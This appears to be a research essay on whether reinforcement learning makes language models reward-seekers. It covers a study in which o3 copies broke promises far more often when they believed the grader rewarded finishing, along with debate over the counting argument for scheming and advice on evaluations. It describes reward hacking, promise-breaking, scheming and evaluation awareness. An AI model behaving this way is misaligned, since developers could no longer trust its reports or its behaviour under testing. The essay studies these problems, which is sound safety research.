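Developers now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work. The score depends on what the model does, not why. Geodesic, the research group that led the pretraining study, therefore studies models just before this stage. It describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which patterns that are already common can become even more common.

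A model may do good work because it expects the grader to reward it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes such reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model is reward-seeking without hacking if it sees that it could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the expected test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. An agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is hacking the reward, but it doesn't have to know that a reward exists.

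A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different artificial documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

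The researchers could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved the description or recognized that it was being tested. Giving the two copies opposite beliefs also helps cancel out any effect of reading about honesty, since both read about it.

The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

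| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, even when the company's leaders wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in preferences about coding style, averaged over 14 tests. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run. Further training had therefore mainly increased the grader's influence, rather than that of any authority the documents mentioned.

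The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

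Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and a strategy becomes 1% more common each time it earns a reward. The strategy of asking what the grader wants works in every environment, but it starts out 1,000 times rarer than habits that each work in only one. If all the steps take place in a single environment, this strategy and the habit that works there become more common at the same rate, so the strategy stays 1,000 times rarer.

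If the same 1,000 steps are instead spread evenly over 10 environments, each local habit earns rewards in 100 steps, while the general strategy earns them in all 1,000. The general strategy gains on each habit by a factor of 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700, and ends up nearly eight times as common as each one. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking win even if its starting probability is low.

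Varied training worked in CoinRun because moving the coin made "move right" fail in some levels, so the agent had to learn something else. But no change of environment can make "do what the grader rewards" fail in training, because the grader always determines the score.

Wanting to do what the user asks and seeking reward are both general strategies, so varied training should favor either one over habits tied to particular tasks. They earn different scores only when the grader makes a mistake, and then reward-seeking scores higher. With a nearly perfect grader, the outcome would depend mostly on which strategy was more common before reinforcement learning began. If that is right, the experiments on pretraining and on reward-seeking concern two parts of the same problem.

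Good behavior can also spread. OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including outside the training areas and under adversarial pressure. This looks like the positive counterpart of emergent misalignment. But a model that had become better at guessing what graders like might also improve on many benchmarks, so repeating Højmark and colleagues' test on these models would be useful.

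### Whether most goals that fit are bad ones

Some researchers have argued that an unintended goal is likely even without evidence about a particular system. In its general form, the argument runs:

1. Many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training.
2. Only a small share of them are the intended goal or close enough to it.
3. Training is about equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit.
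4. Training will therefore probably produce an unintended goal.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. A system that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. More possible goals therefore lead to scheming, so training should tend to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

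CoinRun supports the first premise, and the second is plausible for complicated human aims. The third is the weak point, and Belrose and Pope (2024) attack it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and a network in one study learned from only 992 of them. Networks trained this way do generalize, even though almost every rule that fits those 992 sums gives wrong answers on the rest. If training picked such rules at random, the network would practically never learn to add.

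As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the answer is that learners don't treat all rules as equally likely. Belrose and Pope add that bad solutions are available. Researchers who deliberately searched for them found networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new cases. These networks' connection strengths were usually close to those that ordinary training finds, but in one example, ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

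They also object that counting gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. If the only options are "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets 50%. If one lists every possible long-term goal separately, schemers get most of the probability, even though the AI system is the same.

Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training data and only one is intended. If all are equally likely, the chance of the intended goal is 0.1%. If the learner's bias makes the intended goal 10,000 times as likely as each of the others, its chance is 10,000 ÷ 10,999, or about 91%. But if the bias favors an unintended goal by the same factor, the chance of the intended one falls to about 1 in 11,000. All three cases have 1,000 goals, so we learn very little from counting them unless we also know the bias.

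Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a "hazy" version of the argument more convincing: there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so we should at least take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have said the same about networks that memorize their training data, and would have been wrong. Other defenders of the argument respond that researchers had to develop methods to prevent such memorization, and that nobody yet has equally reliable methods for preventing scheming.

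I would put more weight on a different reply, because it uses the coin example directly.

Networks that learn to add succeed on new cases of the same kind as their training cases. The CoinRun agent did too, handling new levels well as long as the coin was in its usual place. A bias against memorization helped it learn to play, but did not make it prefer the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Evidence that networks generalize to new cases of the same kind therefore doesn't show that they learn the intended goal when two goals fit the training data equally well.

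Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have goals in the sense the argument requires. Much as in shard theory, they see a system as a collection of habits and a "goal" as a convenient summary of the resulting behavior. On this view, training only has to produce the right behavior in the situations the system is likely to meet. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a network stores its goal in a separate place. But the agent ran past the coin whether or not it stored a goal that way, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

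The counting argument therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an unintended goal is, but it still shows that good behavior in training isn't enough to establish that a system has the intended goal. Measurements of the actual bias are mixed. Small changes to the training data helped a great deal in CoinRun and in the pretraining study, while training o3 without safety measures increased its tendency to try to satisfy the grader.

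### What an evaluation has to report

Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest with customers and finds that it is also honest when it gives medical advice. Before concluding that the model has learned to value honesty in general, the developer should name the other explanations that predict the same result. For example, the model might be saying what it expects a grader to reward, or it might have learned honesty about medicine separately in pretraining.

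The evaluation then needs a case in which these explanations predict different behavior. For example, the copy of Højmark and colleagues' later o3 model that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. That would look like a strong result on its own, but the copy with the opposite belief kept it 13% of the time.

The developer should also describe every stage of training, including what the pretraining text and later examples contained about similar situations, such as giving medical advice. Comparing versions of the model from before and after each stage would help show where its honesty came from. Outsiders who can't inspect the training data can still judge how well the behavior holds up, but they have less basis for saying that a value spread from one area to another.

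A success rate also needs a baseline. In CoinRun, the baseline was how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. For the honest model, it might be the score of a version given the same amount of training on unrelated material. The report should include changes in general ability and in how often the model refuses to answer, since a model can lie less often by declining hard questions. Scores from more than one judge would show whether the result depends on the judge.

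The developer should report whether the model could detect that it was being tested. OpenAI notes that awareness of evaluations has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test helps, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. A better check is to vary the signs of a test, or the model's beliefs about it, and see whether the behavior changes.

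A model that passes all these checks may still have a goal that nobody thought to test for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward is only one of several similar motivations, some of them at least as plausible. The developer should therefore state which alternatives the tests ruled out and over what range of situations, and limit any claim of a generalized value to that range.
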